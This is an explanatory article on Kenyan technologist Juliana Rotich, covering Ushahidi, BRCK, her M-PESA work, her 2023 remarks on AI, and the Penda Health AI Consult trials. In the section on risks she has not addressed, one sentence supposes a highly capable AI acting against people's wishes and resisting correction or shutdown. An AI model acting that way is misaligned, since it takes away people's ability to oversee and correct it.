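# Juliana Rotich on AI, technology policy and Africa's place in AI governance

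## Who is Juliana Rotich, and what has she built?

Juliana Rotich (born 1977) is a Kenyan technologist best known as a co-founder of Ushahidi, open-source software that collects and maps reports from the public. Kenyans first used it in 2008. The non-profit that makes it is also called Ushahidi, Swahili for "testimony". She also co-founded BRCK, a Kenyan company whose battery-backed modem keeps people online where power and networks are unreliable. From 2022 she worked on M-PESA, the mobile-money service run by the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom, and in 2023 she agreed to serve on an outside committee that advises the Gates Foundation on AI. She has spent most of her career collecting data, widening internet access and moving money by phone. Most of that work came before generative AI, the systems that produce text or images on request.

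### Early career

Rotich went to school in Kenya, moved to the United States at 18 and took a computer science degree at the University of Missouri–Kansas City. In 1999 she joined the telecoms operator Sprint, where she set up routers. The pay was low, she told the South African news site TechCentral in May 2013, so she took a second job as a network engineer at a small data centre. She left Sprint in 2005 for InterCall in Chicago. A year later she moved to National Seminars Group, where she designed and maintained databases, and in 2007 she became a data analyst at Hewitt Associates.

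That same year a fellowship took her to a TED conference in Arusha, Tanzania, where she met Erik Hersman and Ory Okolloh. She founded Ushahidi with them when the disputed result of Kenya's December 2007 presidential election set off weeks of killing and displacement.

Rotich has given Ushahidi's founding date as 2007, while TechCentral and most biographies give 2008. Kenyans voted on 27 December 2007, and the violence followed the announcement of the result on 30 December, so 2008 is the safer date for a working website. She moved back to Kenya properly in 2011 and was Ushahidi's executive director from then until 2015, when she moved to its board. In 2013 she told TechCentral that her daily work involved 25 people in eight time zones.

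### How Ushahidi works

The method is crowdsourcing, or collecting information from many members of the public, here by text message, email and web form. Rotich gives her fullest account in *Ushahidi*, an interview that the journal *Field Actions Science Reports* published in June 2017. An invented report from January 2008 illustrates the steps.

Suppose a shopkeeper in a Rift Valley town saw a gang set fire to three houses on her street. She could text the Kenyan site what happened, where and when, without a smartphone or internet connection, because it took reports by mobile phone as well as over the web.

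The people who run the map, not the software, then have to decide whether to believe the shopkeeper. Rotich told the journal that testimonies must be verified, but that the method depends on the organisation that sets up the map. Ushahidi provides toolkits with guidance. To check the report of burning houses, a careful moderator might ring the shopkeeper back, look for a second message from the same street, or ask a local reporter to go and look.

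A moderator then adds the report to the map. A text message from a basic phone has no coordinates, so the moderator has to work out where "behind the bus station" is and mark the spot, with the date, a short description and a category such as arson. Anyone who opens the site can now see the fire alongside every other incident the moderators have accepted.

Readers then decide how to use the reports. A relief group may notice that reports cluster around one town and send supplies there, or a driver may choose another road. Months later, a researcher can compare the dated list of incidents with the official account. Rotich stressed this last use when she spoke to TechCentral in 2013 about a pollution map in Louisiana, describing the residents who contributed to it as "building an archive and, as a result, a body of evidence". If no organisation with vehicles or authority is watching the map,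 the shopkeeper's report only adds to the archive.

### Where the method fails

False reports are the obvious problem. A second message about the same fire will reassure a moderator, but both messages may come from people who heard the same rumour. Confirmation requires a second witness who saw the event independently, and finding one can take hours or days in a town where people are afraid to go outdoors. Moderators can publish quickly and let some rumours through, or wait and publish an outdated map. The choice matters more in communal violence than in most other settings, because a false report of an attack by one group can provoke a real attack on that group.

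Ushahidi's maps can also miss events in places without phones or network coverage. Rotich acknowledged in the 2017 interview that Ushahidi will always be easier to use where connectivity is high, but said the team designed it for rural areas too and gathered information from them in 2007 and 2008. Uneven reporting can make the maps misleading. If two districts each have ten attacks, but witnesses report five in the first and one in the second, a reader who takes the points on the map as a full count will conclude that the first district is five times as violent. An area with no points may be peaceful, or people there may have been unable to send a message. Text messaging narrows this gap by reaching people whom a web form would miss, but it leaves out anyone with no phone, signal or credit.

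The third weakness is that a report can endanger its sender. The shopkeeper's message carries her phone number, so anyone who holds the stored messages can find her. Removing her name and number from the public page gives her only partial protection. If her shop is the only building with a view of the burned houses, the gang may work out from the description alone who reported them. The risk is greater where the state takes part in the violence and has power over the phone companies. Activists have used Ushahidi in such conditions; Rotich listed the reporting of violence in Syria among its later uses. A precise location helps rescuers but also makes the witness easier to identify, so moderators have to judge how much detail to publish in each report.

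### How widely people have used it

Early versions of Ushahidi's software took some technical skill to install, and running a server was difficult and costly. Ushahidi therefore offered a hosted service on its own machines, which Rotich said cut the time to set up a new map from 30 minutes to three. TechCentral described one such service, Crowdmap, when it launched in May 2013.

Organisations then used the software well beyond Kenya, including to locate earthquake victims in Haiti and to coordinate demonstrations during the Arab Spring. In Louisiana, the environmental group LA Bucket Brigade used it to collect residents' reports of pollution after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In Nairobi, the Voice of Kibera project gave residents of a large informal settlement a way to report local problems to the authorities. Rotich said in the 2017 interview that the main users were civil society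 and community groups, along with media, activists, researchers and some government bodies. Ushahidi paid for its work with grants from foundations and digital companies and by selling custom mapping, training and support.

Rotich put Ushahidi's total at 90,000 deployments (separate maps) since 2007, with 6.5 million posts in 160 countries, or about 72 posts per map. Since a new map took three minutes to create, the 90,000 probably include many trials and abandoned projects. The number of posts is a better guide to real activity, though it does not show how many were true or led anyone to act. Rotich acknowledged that Ushahidi could not count its users, because the platform had no login system. The figures may also be somewhat older than the publication date, as she described a tool that dated from October 2015 as work in progress.

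Rotich said the original Kenyan site had 450,000 users between 2007 and 2008. That looks high for a new volunteer website in a country where few people were then online, and she did not explain how they were counted.

### iHub, BRCK and BASF

While Ushahidi grew, Rotich also helped to start iHub, a shared workspace in Nairobi for programmers and technology start-ups. Sources describe her role differently. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Juliana Rotich* lists her as a co-founder, and Lionesses of Africa's *Quote of the day* lists her as a former trustee. *Juliana Rotich to head Safaricom’s fintech integration unit*, a report in the Nairobi newspaper The Standard, describes her as "instrumental" in setting up both iHub and Gearbox, another Kenyan venture. These descriptions are compatible, since she could have helped to found iHub and then sat on its board, but none of them describes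 her as its manager.

BRCK grew out of the Ushahidi team, which was raising money for the BRCK modem on Kickstarter in May 2013. The chemical company BASF (2018) said when it hired Rotich that she had co-founded BRCK Inc. and headed its non-profit affiliate, where she led partnerships until February 2017. The Skoll Foundation's *Juliana Rotich* is consistent with this, describing her as executive director of BRCK.org and a member of the founding team of BRCK Inc. Several biographies are less exact and call her executive director of BRCK, which suggests that she ran the company. She was still on the company's board when she joined Safaricom in 2022.

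After leaving the affiliate, she worked as a consultant for Novato Africa, where she arranged partnerships for a start-up competition. In May 2018 BASF made her head of its East African business. She had sat on the company's sustainability advisory council until the month before. The job was commercial management in the chemical industry, a departure from everything she had done before. She left in December 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *Juliana Rotich*, which also mentions a financial-technology start-up that was still working in secret.

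That start-up was very probably Boya, a Nairobi firm. In October 2020, the Oxford Internet Institute's series *Black Heroes of the Internet* named Rotich as Boya's co-founder and head of strategic partnerships (Nash, 2020).

### Connecting businesses to M-PESA

Rotich announced her move to Safaricom in a tweet on 15 March 2022, writing that she was delighted to join the company "to advance Fintech Integration solutions". Khusoko's *Juliana Rotich to head Safaricom’s fintech businesses* (2022) reproduced the tweet. Her title was Head of Fintech Integration Solutions.

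She joined the part of Safaricom that brought in the most income. The Standard reported that in the six months to September 2021, M-PESA generated about 40 per cent of the company's service revenue, compared with 34.2 per cent from voice calls. M-PESA lets people without a bank account hold and send money using an account tied to their phone number. Its value to a business depends on whether the business's computers can connect to it, and integration is the work of building that connection.

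A customer using M-PESA to buy shoes from a Kenyan website has to enter the shop's number and the price on her phone by hand if the site isn't linked to the payment system, and someone at the shop has to match her payment to her order. When the site is linked, it sends Safaricom her phone number and the amount due. She enters her PIN at a prompt on her phone, and M-PESA moves the money. The shop's computer then receives a confirmation and releases the order.

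Sources describe her unit differently. The Standard put her in charge of financial products that run on M-PESA, including M-Shwari and KCB M-Pesa, which offer savings and small loans over the phone, and Fuliza, an overdraft that lets a payment go through when the customer's balance is too low. Two later biographies, 4GAMECHANGERS's *Juliana Rotich* and the Doha Forum's *Juliana Rotich*, describe her job as leading the development of M-PESA integrations for "strategic stakeholders", apparently meaning large partners. The descriptions overlap, because the three products are themselves integrations in which a bank provides the credit and M-PESA provides the customers and the means of payment. Neither biography names a specific integration that her team built, so her personal contribution is hard to judge. Musoba (2026), in *Safaricom Bets on M-Pesa to Become Kenya’s Digital Economy OS*, reported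 in November 2026 that Safaricom was expanding M-PESA further, into investments.

Princeton University's *Juliana Rotich, Information Technologist and Entrepreneur, Kenya* (2025), the notice for a lecture she was to give in November 2025, lists her as a former member of Safaricom's board of directors and does not mention a staff job. The evidence for the staff job is much stronger and includes her own tweet and Kenyan press reports from the week of her appointment. The confusion probably comes from her board seat at a related company, Safaricom Money Transfer Service Ltd, which both The Standard and HapaKenya's *Safaricom appoints Juliana Rotich as the head of fintech integration* (2022) include among her directorships.

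### Her present position

Rotich was still at Safaricom in September 2023, when the Kenyan technology site Techweez reported her Gates Foundation appointment in *Safaricom's Juliana Rotich Joins Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation Board* (2023). Despite the headline, she had joined an advisory committee, not the foundation's board. She seems to have left Safaricom by 2025. *Juliana Rotich*, a profile from the speakers' bureau AAE Speakers last updated that year, lists her as chief executive of Electronic Citizens Solutions, a Kenyan company that works on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems through which a state identifies people, takes payments and delivers services.

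The company is probably the one hired to maintain eCitizen, the Kenyan government's online services portal. Musau (2025) reported in *Inside multimillion-shilling agreements, the private companies behind eCitizen* that a senior official, Belio Kipsang, told a parliamentary committee in April 2025 that the Immigration Department had hired a consortium of three private firms to maintain the portal. Musau gave the consortium's name as ECS, short for Electronic Citizen Services. The initials and line of business match those of Rotich's company, but the last word of the name does not, and Musau does not connect Rotich with the consortium.

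Her job in late 2026 is therefore uncertain. She is most likely chief executive of Electronic Citizens Solutions, but the only evidence is a promotional profile from 2025, and Princeton's notice of November 2025 listed no current employer. If she does run the company, and it is the eCitizen contractor, she has moved from building tools that citizens use to report on events to running the system they use to deal with the state.

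## What has she said about AI's benefits and risks for Africa?

Rotich's fullest known statement on AI is four sentences long. The Gates Foundation (2023) quoted it on 10 August 2023 in the full release announcing nearly 50 grants for projects that use large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. The grants went to researchers in low- and middle-income countries, a World Bank grouping that includes almost all of Africa. Rotich had agreed to serve on the foundation's new AI advisory committee.

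She said technological advances too often "deliver uneven benefits in many parts of the world" because of existing discrimination, inequality and bias, and that AI was "no different". She said developers in the Global North (the richer countries) make most of the tools, and the data they use from poorer regions is "often incomplete or inaccurate". She wanted developers to act responsibly and keep the end user's needs in mind. She ended by saying that "solutions can be transformative when they are locally inspired".

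She did not mention Africa or name any tool, dataset or country. Press offices often draft or edit the quotations in their releases, so some of the wording may be the foundation's, but she was willing to have the position attributed to her.

Her next known statement related to AI was a LinkedIn post, which Sakwa (2023) quoted on 20 September 2023 in a Techweez report on her appointment. In the post, she said she was "honored" to join the committee and looked forward to working with its experts, but gave no opinion about AI.

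### The Dakar panel

Rotich spoke directly about Africa on 10 October 2023 in Dakar, Senegal, at the annual meeting of Grand Challenges, the Gates Foundation's open competitions for research grants. *AI for the World* (2023), Grand Challenges' web page for the video of the discussion, lists her fellow panellists as Bill Gates, Rwanda's health minister Sabin Nsanzimana, Sierra Leone's chief minister David Sengeh and the South African researcher Rachel Adams. Larry Madowo of CNN moderated. The quotations here come from an allAfrica report, which quoted a few of her sentences in full and paraphrased others.

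Her most distinctive point in Dakar was that Africans have commercial interests in AI too. "The commercial interests are not only for the global north," she said. Africans needed to work out what theirs were, since these "go hand-in-hand with social interests". She saw openings for private companies in the work that Grand Challenges supports. According to allAfrica, she also wanted young Africans to have the tools to understand AI and become developers themselves. She was describing Africans as people who would build AI products and profit from them, which goes further than her August statement. A developer in California could satisfy that statement by consulting African users more carefully.

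She also said that AI was at "a very critical junction of the beginning" and that "we can decide the intent". She asked what people intended in health and agriculture and what outcomes they wanted. She said companies, governments and philanthropists would have to create the conditions for AI to work as intended.

Rotich's reported remarks don't make clear who "we" are. If "we" means Africans, her optimism depends on how much of the technology they control. A Kenyan clinic that rents an American model, for example, can decide what to use it for, but has no say in how the developer trains or prices it, or when the developer withdraws it.

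Adams was more wary of commercial motives. She wanted women to lead AI development because, in her view, they keep social impact in mind, and she warned that developers would otherwise put competition and profit ahead of people's livelihoods. Her institute, Research ICT Africa (2023), was a partner of the foundation and was helping its grantees with the ethics of their projects, so she was not an outside critic of the event.

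Rotich's last known remarks on AI date from 2023, and her views may have changed since. She was due to give one of the Africa Impact Lectures at Princeton on 20 November 2025. Princeton described her in the listing as an influence on conversations about "innovation, governance, and ethical tech", but did not name AI as the subject. A recording may exist, but none is easy to find.

### A foreign model in Nairobi clinics

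Her claim that the Global North makes most AI tools is still broadly true. The companies with the strongest models in 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. The main exception is China, which diplomats usually group with the Global South and whose developers make the best models that anyone can download and run.

It is harder to say what local people can do with a foreign model. The best evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and often work without a senior colleague to consult. Penda used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build AI Consult, a tool to check the officers' work.

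When a clinician finishes one section of a patient's electronic record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to the next, the tool sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green produces a tick, and yellow produces a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that she must acknowledge before she continues, though she can still keep her decision. In one case, a red warning led a clinician to remove an antibiotic that the patient did not need.

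Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explained in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda's staff wrote instructions to accompany each record instead of retraining the model. The instructions included a summary of clinical guidelines, facts about Penda's clinics and sample answers in each colour. Staff made many other changes after watching clinicians use the tool. They stopped it from requesting tests that the clinics could not perform, and relaxed the rules on incomplete patient histories because constant red warnings would have taught clinicians to ignore them all. They had considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to take back.

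Even so, in the first month clinicians with the tool left serious warnings unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see the warnings. Penda responded by coaching clinicians, having a respected colleague at each clinic promote the tool, and showing clinicians figures on how they compared with their peers. Unresolved warnings then fell substantially.

### Did patients benefit?

Korom and colleagues studied the rollout from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits, which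 implies that the doctors found such an error in roughly a third of visits without the tool.

Those are large effects, but the doctors were judging written records. A tool that prompts a clinician to write fuller notes will improve her rating even if she treats the patient the same way. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

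*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, describes a later trial that measured patient outcomes more rigorously. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

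| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, for example, 585 of the patients analysed saw a clinician without the tool and only 90 saw one with it. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23 per cent. The uncertainty ranged from a 45 per cent cut to an 8 per cent increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit. In absolute terms, the plausible effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

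The tool did improve clinicians' written work. In a review of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. But they found no difference in several areas of care, including correct use of antibiotics, treatment of high blood pressure and diagnosis of malnutrition in children.

Clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's advice, even when it was good. Experts examined 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed it fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in 284 cases. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, and the trial paper suggests that inconsistent use may have weakened its effect on patients.

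Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026), a US public broadcaster, described a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and credited AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. If she had missed the defect, the baby might well have seemed no worse 14 days later, and the trial would have recorded no failure. One case cannot show how often this happens. Agweyu and colleagues calculated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

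### How far the evidence supports her

The Penda studies partly support Rotich's claim about locally inspired solutions. Nairobi staff made a foreign model fit Kenyan practice, and their attention to the end user got clinicians to act on its warnings. But "transformative" is too strong a word for a tool that has not yet been shown to make patients healthier. Neither study compared AI Consult with an unadapted GPT-4o, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the local work.

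An older Penda system may be a better example of what she meant. In 2019 and 2020 the company added simple decision trees, with no AI, to its electronic records to remind clinicians of the guidelines for a few common conditions. Korom and colleagues reported that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year. Penda was making other improvements at the same time, so the rise cannot all be attributed to the reminders. The reminders may also have left less for AI Consult to improve.

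Rotich's complaint about data differs from the one raised by Agweyu and colleagues, who wrote that most of the training data for language models comes from high-income health systems. This may leave the models poorly suited to the diseases, record-keeping and resources of poorer countries. If clinics record every fever as malaria without testing for it, a model trained on their records will learn something false. If the training data includes hardly any Kenyan records, the model's answers will reflect what is common elsewhere. Better record-keeping would fix the first problem. The second requires more African data or, as at Penda, instructions that supply the missing context.

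There is little direct evidence here for either fault. Agweyu and colleagues raised the concern in their introduction, citing a 2018 article that predates today's language models. Their own review of red warnings is mildly reassuring, since most of the advice suited the setting once the model was given Kenyan guidelines, but it could not reveal problems that the model failed to flag.

The Penda results also do not show how well the model handles African languages. AI Consult read typed notes, which Kenyan clinicians generally write in English, and patients never used it. Language will matter much more in Horizon 1000, a $50 million project by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI to support 1,000 African clinics, starting in Rwanda. Arise TV's *Bill Gates*, a news report on the project, quoted Gates as saying that patients would be able to describe their symptoms "in their local language". If the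 system misinterprets a patient's word as chest pain, following local guidelines will not correct the resulting advice.

A model that does well in English may do poorly in Kinyarwanda or Dholuo, which can be checked by giving it the same questions in each language and comparing its scores. Researchers are working on such tests. In October 2025, David Ifeoluwa Adelani gave a lecture on extending the evaluation of language models to many languages. It was part of Princeton CDH's *African Languages in the Age of AI (AAA) Speaker Series*, a programme separate from the one that invited Rotich.

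The choice of test site fits her broader claim that technology spreads its benefits unevenly. Penda is a private urban network that has kept electronic records since 2017 and already audited its clinicians' work. Many of its patients live in low-income neighbourhoods, but they pay in cash or through insurance. Agweyu and colleagues warned that the results might not carry over to rural or public clinics, though they thought places with weaker care might gain more. Penda's example shows how much equipment and organisation a clinic may need before it can use AI well, but a single network is not enough to establish that discrimination or bias decides who gets AI first.

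The trial also complicates her remark that commercial and social interests go together. Running the model cost about four US cents per patient, while antibiotic spending fell by about 15 cents. That saves a health system money, before counting the software's other costs. But a clinic that sells drugs from its own pharmacy could be paying for a tool that reduces its sales, so the two interests coincide only if someone pays the clinic for better care.

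### Risks she has and has not addressed

Rotich's known remarks cover unequal benefits, bias, poor data and products designed without regard for their users. In Dakar she also said Africans need to become developers and decide what they want AI to do. Her call for responsible and ethical development is too general to count as a view on any other risk.

She is not known to have discussed whether AI might take jobs, help governments watch their citizens or help criminals commit fraud. Her known remarks also do not cover Agweyu and colleagues' concern that clinicians who rely on automated advice may lose their own skills, or the risk of losing control over advanced AI, in which a highly capable system acts against people's wishes and they cannot correct or stop it.

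Her silence on these subjects doesn't show that she dismisses them, because she made both sets of remarks at Gates Foundation events and announcements on health and development, and allAfrica reported only part of what she said in Dakar. The foundation put "safety" in its committee's name, but that doesn't reveal her opinion either. When she spoke of deciding AI's "intent", she was asking what people should use AI for, whereas researchers who worry about loss of control ask whether an AI system will pursue the goals people give it.

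## What do her views on data and internet access imply for AI in Africa?

Rotich made her main statements on data and internet access between 2013 and 2017, before today's chatbots. She is not known to have applied them to AI, so any such application is an inference. She wanted officials to use information that citizens collect, and she wanted internet connections that keep working during a power cut. Both matter to AI because a model needs accurate data about the people it serves, and those people need a connection to use it. She is not known to have discussed who should own the computers that run AI.

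### Citizens' data and African cities

Her fullest remarks on citizens' data come from the interview that *Field Actions Science Reports* published in June 2017, in an issue on smart cities (cities that use digital technology to run their services). Asked what African smart cities should deal with next, Rotich answered that technology could "reconnect governments and citizens". Residents would report what they needed, and local authorities would direct their resources accordingly.

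She gave examples of data moving in both directions. Map Kibera, which began in 2009, produced the first digital map of the Nairobi settlement and then launched Voice of Kibera, a reporting site that runs on Ushahidi. South Africa's Municipal Barometer, modelled on a Dutch project, gives residents data about their council, including how it spends public money. A woman whose street has no water could report the fault on a map like Kibera's, then use a site like the Barometer to check what the council had spent on pipes.

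Rotich said such projects help citizens "regain their decision-making power", but she named no council that had changed a decision because of them. AI would not make councils respond to citizens. A city could use a language model to sort thousands of text messages about burst pipes and group those about the same pipe, which would save clerks a lot of reading. The city would still need a repair crew, and residents who write in a language the model handles badly might wait longest.

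### What the UN group recommended

Rotich also worked on data at the United Nations. In 2014–15 she was a member of the Independent Expert Advisory Group on a Data Revolution, which Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up in August 2014 to propose better ways of collecting and using data on development. The group of more than 20 experts published its recommendations in *A World That Counts* in November 2014. They are the group's collective work and aren't evidence of her personal views.

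The group worried about people whom official data misses. Countries had no record of the births of nearly 230 million children under five, and most datasets left out indigenous people and slum dwellers, such as the residents of Kibera. The group also worried that richer countries and private companies were learning to use data much faster than poor countries' governments.

It called for a UN-led agreement on common standards, including standards for privacy and human rights. It recommended new funding for national statistics offices and for teaching people to use data, and a global partnership to coordinate the work. It also proposed a network for sharing technology and some quick projects, such as a "data lab" to develop measures for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

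Davis (2014) complained in *A World that Counts vs. A World that Hides* that the most important recommendation, improving the skills of people inside governments and organisations, was the one without a catchy new body to go with it. The criticism was fair, because donors can announce a partnership quickly, whereas a statistics office may need years to train its staff.

The report warns that decisions based on unchecked data can accidentally harm people. It predates large language models, but the warning applies directly to them. Rotich made a similar complaint about poor data in AI in 2023, but so many people share this complaint that it doesn't show the report influenced her.

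### Open data and data sovereignty

The group proposed that data on public matters, and data that public money pays for, should be "open by default", with narrow exceptions for privacy and security. Under its definition, open data must be in a form that a computer can process, which excludes a table in a scanned document. The licence must also let anyone reuse the data, commercially or otherwise, without restrictions.

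Data sovereignty is the claim that a country or community should control data about its own people. It can conflict with openness because an open licence cannot favour local users. Suppose Kenya's agriculture ministry publishes ten years of crop disease records under an open licence. A five-person company in Nairobi can use them to build an advice service, but an AI developer in California can do the same and sell its service to Kenyan farmers. If the ministry charges foreign companies for the records, or forbids anyone to copy them to servers abroad, the records no longer meet the group's definition of open.

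Open government data helps small local users most. A five-person company probably can't negotiate for records or collect its own, as a large developer can. Open records also let journalists and residents check what a government says about itself. If African governments withhold their data, models will still be trained mainly on data from elsewhere, so a Kenyan farmer may get advice suited to farms in Iowa.

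The argument for sovereignty is mostly about who profits. In *Data was never free*, Soy argues that when a Kenyan farmer's cropping patterns help to train a global model, neither the farmer nor Kenya gets a share of the value. She thinks African countries now have bargaining power because AI developers need more varied data. That is plausible for scarce data, such as recordings of African languages, but less so for data that developers can easily replace.

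However, national control would not necessarily help farmers. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Digital Colonialism Threatens Kenya's Silicon Savannah*, hundreds of thousands of Kenyan smallholders supply data to platforms such as DigiFarm. Insurers, lenders and others can use this data, often with little transparency, and farmers must pay for the resulting advice. The article blames foreign control, but DigiFarm is a service of Safaricom, a Kenyan company.

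Critics of sovereignty add that some governments have used it to justify internet shutdowns and surveillance of their opponents. Soy accepts that this danger is real, and judges sovereignty by whether citizens benefit from their government's control over data and have rights under it. She notes that the African Union's data policy framework supports sovereignty but warns against crude rules that force companies to keep data in the country, and calls for independent regulators. *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development* (Salami, 2024) cites a 2023 count in which 36 of Africa's 54 countries had data protection laws and only 26 had an authority to enforce them.

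Open data and data sovereignty conflict less than they seem to. Supporters of sovereignty direct much of their criticism at the private collection of personal data, which the UN group never proposed to open. The group listed privacy and ownership of personal data among the rights that governments should protect. The harder cases are public records that identify nobody, such as crop statistics and maps. Brookings' *AI sovereignty in Kenya* suggests data commons, or shared pools of data with agreed rules, as one way to combine local control with foreign partnership. A commons could give Kenyan researchers free access and charge large companies, although someone would have to enforce payment.

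Rotich is not known to have taken a position on data sovereignty. *A World That Counts* mentions it once, in passing, but the wording is the group's and may not reflect her own view. Her praise for the Municipal Barometer suggests that she wants citizens to see their government's data, but people on either side of the sovereignty debate could want that.

### How BRCK kept people online

The UN group called for wider access to broadband but did not examine the subject in its report. Rotich was already working on internet access. In a June 2013 TEDGlobal talk, *Meet BRCK, Internet access built for Africa*, she described moving from Chicago, where she had never dealt with a blackout, to Nairobi, where blackouts were routine. Each blackout also cut off her internet connection, and she had to find a modem and switch over by hand.

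When the mains failed, the BRCK modem automatically switched to its battery and connected to the nearest mobile network, so the laptops in an office stayed online. Rotich said the battery lasted eight hours. The team also planned to let the modem hold several SIM cards and switch to the fastest network. She said the modem could be the main connection in rural areas, with a satellite attachment for very remote ones.

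The modem still needed a working mobile mast. Operators often fit masts with batteries or generators, but a long enough power cut can exhaust those too.

Making hardware in Nairobi was difficult. Rotich said the team had carried components from the United States to Kenya as "mules", and that local investors did not finance such projects. The team turned to the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and raised $172,107 against a target of $125,000, according to HeroX. By September 2014 it was shipping orders to buyers in 45 countries.

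### Free Wi-Fi, and who paid for it

*BRCK provides free, public Wi-Fi on Kenyan ride-hail buses* (Sbeglia Nin, 2019) reported that by August 2019 BRCK thought Africa's internet problem was no longer availability but affordability. Its answer was Moja, a free public Wi-Fi service that started in Kenyan minibuses. Moja launched in 2017 or 2018, after Rotich had left BRCK's non-profit affiliate, so it is better evidence of the company's approach than of her own work.

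BRCK described Moja's finances in *Moja Public WiFi*, its pandemic-era application to MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures. Businesses and other organisations paid to reach Moja's users, who earned points for time online by watching advertisements, answering surveys or completing small tasks. By November 2019 the service covered nearly 3,000 locations in Kenya and Rwanda and was expanding to South Africa, according to Disrupt Africa's *Kenya's BRCK expands its Moja free Wi-Fi offering to SA* (2019). BRCK later said it had connected more than two million people in three years.

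The weakness was that advertisers pay less to reach people with little money to spend. In Mathare, a crowded Nairobi settlement where BRCK was building a network with the German aid agency GIZ, 3,000 people used Moja each month. BRCK hoped for 100,000 within a year. It acknowledged in its application that it had spent its resources on access and now needed partners with the budgets to sustain the network.

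Unreasonable Group, which supports start-ups, says in its profile *BRCK* that the company has since closed, although the same page lists engineering jobs under BRCK's name from September 2025. Reports differ on when it closed. K24 Digital's *Start-ups facing turbulence in Africa despite heavy funding* (2024) reported in January 2024 that BRCK had folded about three years earlier, mainly because of the pandemic, after raising $4.2 million. Launch Base Africa's *Kenya Hit by New Wave of High-Profile Startup Shutdowns* (2024) says BRCK closed after Kune Foods, which shut in 2022. The later date fits better with Rotich's seat on BRCK's board in March 2022, though company biographies are often out of date.

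Moja also shows how questions of access and data overlap. Salami criticises Facebook's Free Basics, which offered free or subsidised internet access in poorer countries, for harvesting data about its users. Moja was Kenyan, but its surveys also gave sponsors information about people who could hardly refuse. An AI company could similarly offer Wi-Fi to users in exchange for labelling images or rating a chatbot's answers. That would bring more Africans online and into the training data, but most of them would be in no position to negotiate the terms.

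### Connecting African countries to one another

At the 2014 conference of Design Indaba, a South African design organisation, Rotich argued that linking Africa to the rest of the world was only part of the job. According to Google Arts & Culture's account of the talk, she said that undersea cables still follow the old trade routes along the coast. She saw a "great opportunity in interconnecting the insides of Africa" and named links from South Africa to Kenya, Egypt and Addis Ababa.

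She gave a practical reason in the 2013 TED talk, where she said a call from Kenya to the United States or China cost five shillings, while a call to Rwanda, Ghana or Nigeria cost 30. A Kenyan company therefore paid six times as much to call a customer in those African countries. She was still making the wider argument in August 2016, when *Quote of the Day by Juliana Rotich* (Hawken, 2016) quoted her as saying that Africans needed to visit other African countries if trade between them was to be more than talk.

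She also told the Design Indaba audience that translation was Ushahidi's biggest lesson in reaching more countries. The software was available in more than 30 languages, and the team had to make it work in Arabic, which reads from right to left. The lesson is relevant to chatbots, but she was talking about menus and forms, which a volunteer can translate in a few days, whereas a language model needs large amounts of text or speech in each language.

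Her case for regional links applies more clearly to AI. Few African countries have enough demand to fill a large data centre, but several could share one if they had fast, cheap connections to it. A Ugandan hospital's records might then be stored in Kenya, which a strict Ugandan rule against exporting data would forbid. The African Union would prefer countries to recognise one another's data protection standards. In March 2026, Open Institute (2026) described a conference at which East African regulators were still discussing how to harmonise their rules.

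### A question from rural Kenya

Suppose a farmer in Makueni County, in south-eastern Kenya, finds brown spots on her beans and asks a chatbot what to do. BRCK's approach would help with some parts of the route her question takes.

She first needs a smartphone, which neither the modem nor Moja provided. Ushahidi's use of text messages suggests that a developer could get round this by building a service that takes questions by text and passes them to a model. She could then describe the spots from a basic phone, but she couldn't send a photograph.

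The phone also needs power, and 600 million Africans have no electricity connection, according to the Africa Bitcoin Conference's *Erik Hersman*. Hersman, who co-founded BRCK, now runs Gridless, which uses bitcoin mining to help pay for rural power. BRCK's modem has a battery, but it would do little for the farmer, whose phone already has its own battery and mobile connection. The modem is more useful to a clinic, school or farmers' cooperative, where one device can keep a whole room online.

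If a mast is in range, the next obstacle is the price of data. A written question and answer might use 20 kilobytes, so a 100-megabyte bundle would cover about 5,000 of them, but only 50 two-megabyte photographs. Free Wi-Fi would therefore help her most with pictures, speech and downloading the app. If no mast is in range, a BRCK modem with a satellite attachment could connect her village, but someone would have to pay for the satellite service.

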